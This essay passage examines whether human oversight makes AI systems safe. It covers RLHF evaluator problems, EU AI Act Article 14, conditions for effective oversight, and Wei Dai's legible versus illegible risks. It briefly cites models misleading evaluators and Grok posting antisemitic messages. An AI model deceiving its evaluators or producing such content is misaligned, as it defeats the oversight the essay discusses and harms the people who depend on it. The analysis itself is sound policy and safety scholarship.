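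Researchers in scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge the work of AI systems that exceed them in knowledge, speed or volume, start with the same operator and ask how she can tell whether the system has done what she wants. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate this from the question of what she wants, listing evaluators who pursue the wrong goals apart from evaluators who cannot judge what they see. They mark each problem as *tractable*, if better practice within this kind of training could address it, or *fundamental*, if fully solving it would take a different method.

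| Problem | Wrong goals or poor judgment? | Casper and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|
| Developers struggle to find representative evaluators and get good feedback from them | Wrong goals | Tractable |
| Some evaluators have harmful biases and opinions | Wrong goals | Tractable |
| An evaluator can deliberately corrupt the data | Wrong goals | Tractable |
| Evaluators make simple mistakes through lack of time, attention or care | Poor judgment | Tractable |
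| Evaluators see only part of what happened | Poor judgment | Tractable |
| Evaluators cannot judge difficult tasks well | Poor judgment | Fundamental |
| Models can mislead evaluators | Poor judgment | Fundamental |

This list does not show that wrong goals are the smaller problem, because the main remedy for them, choosing and instructing evaluators better, depends on who does the choosing. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected evaluators partly for agreeing with its researchers. That works if the researchers care about the people whom the evaluators overlook, but if they do not, it passes their indifference on to the evaluators. Casper and colleagues also consider it a fundamental limitation that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society.

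Poor judgment is a serious problem. In one study, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. But even if scalable oversight solved this problem completely, the manager could still pick a coating that harms the village. Of her 200 coatings, 60 crack early and 80 harm the village, and the two flaws are unrelated, so 24 coatings have both. With perfect oversight, she would reject all 60 that crack. Of the 140 left, 56 harm the village, which is 40%, the same share as before. If the harmful coatings also tend to be cheaper, the chance that she picks one is above 40%.

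It would then be true that humans can evaluate the coatings and that the coatings are safe for the manager. Inferring from the first fact that the coatings are safe for everyone assumes that the evaluator will act on behalf of people who had no part in the evaluation.

### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that recommend whom to hire. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It should protect, among others, applicants whom a biased system rejects.

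The article does not apply yet. It was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

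Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce such risks, and give four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that is not connected to anything does not count.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which somebody who has not slept for two days may be unable to do.
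- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the interests of the people involved.

The first three make her morally responsible for what happens, and all four together make her effective. Epistemic access corresponds closely to *a* in the formula, and fitting intentions correspond roughly to *v*.

Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as the circumstances require. Sterz and colleagues compare that list with their own conditions.

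| What the overseer must be able to do | Matching condition |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
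| Interrupt it safely | Causal power and self-control |

Nothing on the list requires the overseer to want the outcome the article is meant to achieve. Sterz and colleagues conclude that fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent in the legal text", which deals with actions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly describes the duty as a requirement that a human be able to override the system. A recruiter can have that ability and not use it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who knew that an AI system might discriminate were no less likely to follow its advice than to follow fair advice.

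Sterz and colleagues give two examples of overseers with the wrong intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions could deliberately overrule the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly. He would understand the output correctly and his override would work, so the features that make oversight possible would help him discriminate. The other overseer, a human resources manager, bears no malice, but she has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look less suitable.

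The opposite failure occurred on a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, when a faulty sensor caused the software on a Lion Air flight to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots surely wanted to survive, and they had switches that could disconnect the software from the controls, but Boeing had left the software out of their manual. They had causal power and fitting intentions but lacked epistemic access, so telling them about the software could have saved the plane, whereas telling the racist more about the admissions system would make matters worse. *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People* (2026) uses the 737 MAX crashes to show that an aligned system can still be unsafe. Boeing didn't want its planes to crash, and the cause in this case was missing information.

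Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Five are features of the AI system, such as ways to intervene and understandable output. These five improve causal power or epistemic access but not intentions, which depend on things like motivation, training, the design of the job and conflicting roles. A company that sells an AI system can therefore supply every technical feature without affecting whether its customers' overseers care about the people at risk. Accountability can help or hinder oversight. An overseer who must file a report each time she overrules the system may take more care, or may stop overruling it.

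Other recent definitions of oversight leave the same gap or only partly close it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes effectiveness depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. An overseer could meet all three conditions and still ignore an error that hurts a stranger. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) excludes people who approve every decision without real judgment. On its account, an overseer is prepared to step in and reduce the risks, but the ordinary process does not need her for each decision. The factory manager's choice of coating is not oversight in this sense, because nothing happens until she makes it, though a company might call it oversight.

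It would be unfair to blame Article 14 for all of this. A legislator can check whether a system has a stop button much more easily than whether an overseer means well. The Act also has separate rules on risk management and biased data, discrimination is illegal with or without AI, and Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's large fines encourage companies to comply. The mistake is to assume that an overseer with the abilities in Article 14 will achieve its aim. Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems. Software that proposes coatings for storage tanks would probably not count as high-risk, so the villagers could not rely on it.

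### Problems that leaders can see

In 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, divided AI safety problems into *legible* ones, which are obvious or understandable to company leaders and government policymakers, and *illegible* ones, which are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai claims that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well release one with an illegible problem.

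He argues that if a legible problem is all that is holding back a release, solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. He concludes that safety research on legible problems could do harm, and that the most valuable work would be to make illegible problems legible.

Dai says that legibility is a matter of degree, but he defines a legible problem as one that leaders understand and then infers that they will act on it. The inference holds for the cracking, which the manager would act on as soon as she understood it, but not for the runoff, which she understood from the start and did not care about.

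How much this matters depends on how often leaders hold back. Suppose an AI system has one legible flaw that would do *L* units of harm and one illegible flaw that would do *I*. Leaders who see the legible flaw hold the system back with probability *q*, and during the delay somebody finds and fixes both flaws. If nobody works on the legible flaw now, the average harm is (1 − *q*)(*L* + *I*). If researchers fix only that flaw, the leaders release the system and the harm is *I*. Fixing it makes things worse when

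*q* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *I*)

For Dai's warning to be right, leaders would have to hold back more than half the time if the two flaws are equally harmful, but only more than 10% of the time if the illegible flaw is nine times as harmful. His argument can therefore hold even if leaders are often indifferent. It fails if they never hold back, because fixing the legible flaw then removes some harm. In that case, making the illegible flaw legible would achieve nothing, since leaders would release the system anyway.

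Several people who replied to Dai thought that leaders would often go ahead. One wrote that even if researchers clearly showed a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems, competition would push companies to release the system. Another pointed out that people with the right incentives can be very good at not noticing an obvious problem, as with the participants who did not click to learn how their choice would affect a stranger.

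A third reply cited the Pentagon's contract with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced the contract, worth up to $200 million. The problem was highly visible, but officials may have thought that xAI had fixed it or that it did not matter for military work. Three other AI companies also received similar contracts at the same time. The contract is therefore weak evidence that officials knew of a serious risk and accepted it.

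The replies also group people who do not care with people who care but see no point in stopping. A company's leader may fear a dangerous system and still release it because she expects a rival to release one next month. More evidence of the danger would not change her decision, so the disclosure test would wrongly count the danger as something she does not care about. An enforceable agreement with the rival might change her decision, but it would not affect a leader who cared only about being first.

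### Why it can be reasonable to leave indifference out

Christiano says his definition is narrower than others, which does not make it mistaken. He says the problems it leaves out are less urgent and probably need quite different methods. He applies the same limit to his forecasts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says his 10% risk estimate excludes "most of the things people normally worry about" and covers only systems that are not even trying to do what people want. Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment rests on a similar division.

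There is also a good reason to work on obedience first. A tax on the runoff leads the manager to change her instructions to her AI system, which helps the village only if the system follows them. If the system pursued a goal of its own, neither her conscience nor the tax would have much influence on it.

Many harms also fall on the selector, so she has her own reasons to act once she sees them. The manager pays for the cracking, the patient suffers if the protein does not work, and company leaders would not survive a disaster that killed everyone. The last case seems to support Dai's assumption, but a shared danger does not guarantee enough caution. A leader who cares only about herself would accept a 1% chance of killing everyone, or 80 million deaths on average, if the reward were worth more to her than a 1% risk to her own life.

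People usually answer that indifference is a matter for the law. Most of us would rather have courts and parliaments than engineers decide how much the manager owes the village, and the law has ways to make her pay. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective or caused the harm, for example when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That could help people who cannot show how an AI system's proposal injured them.

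This division of work is sensible as long as each side does its part. Engineers leave the operator's values to the law, while Article 14 calls for an overseer with the right abilities and leaves her intentions largely to penalties and her employer. If her employer wants the cheap coating and no penalty applies to the runoff, nobody has dealt with the harm to the village. It is then misleading to say that the system is safe because she oversees it.

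### Questions to ask when someone says a human makes it safe

Someone who claims that AI search is safe because a person makes the final choice should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who is the human? It helps to replace "humans" with a job title and to name the people at risk. "Humans can check the coatings, so they are safe" becomes "The plant manager can check the coatings, so they are safe for the village", and the missing step is easier to notice.
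2. Does the person choosing suffer if the choice is bad? If so, helping her see the harm may be enough. If not, the claim needs evidence about what she does with the information.
3. Has anyone watched her choose after she understood the harm? A study of how many flaws reviewers detect does not show how many they would approve anyway.
4. Who decided what the AI system measures and reports? If the manager asked only about cost and durability, a careful review of the reports will not turn up the runoff.
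5. Was there a less harmful proposal, and what would it have cost her? A person who can only accept one bad option or stop the whole project has much less real choice than the number of proposals suggests.
6. Would refusing make any difference? If a competitor would go ahead anyway, even a selector who cares may approve.
7. What happens if she sees the harm and says yes? The people at risk have some protection if somebody else will find out and can block the choice or make her pay for it. Otherwise, their safety depends on how much she cares about them.
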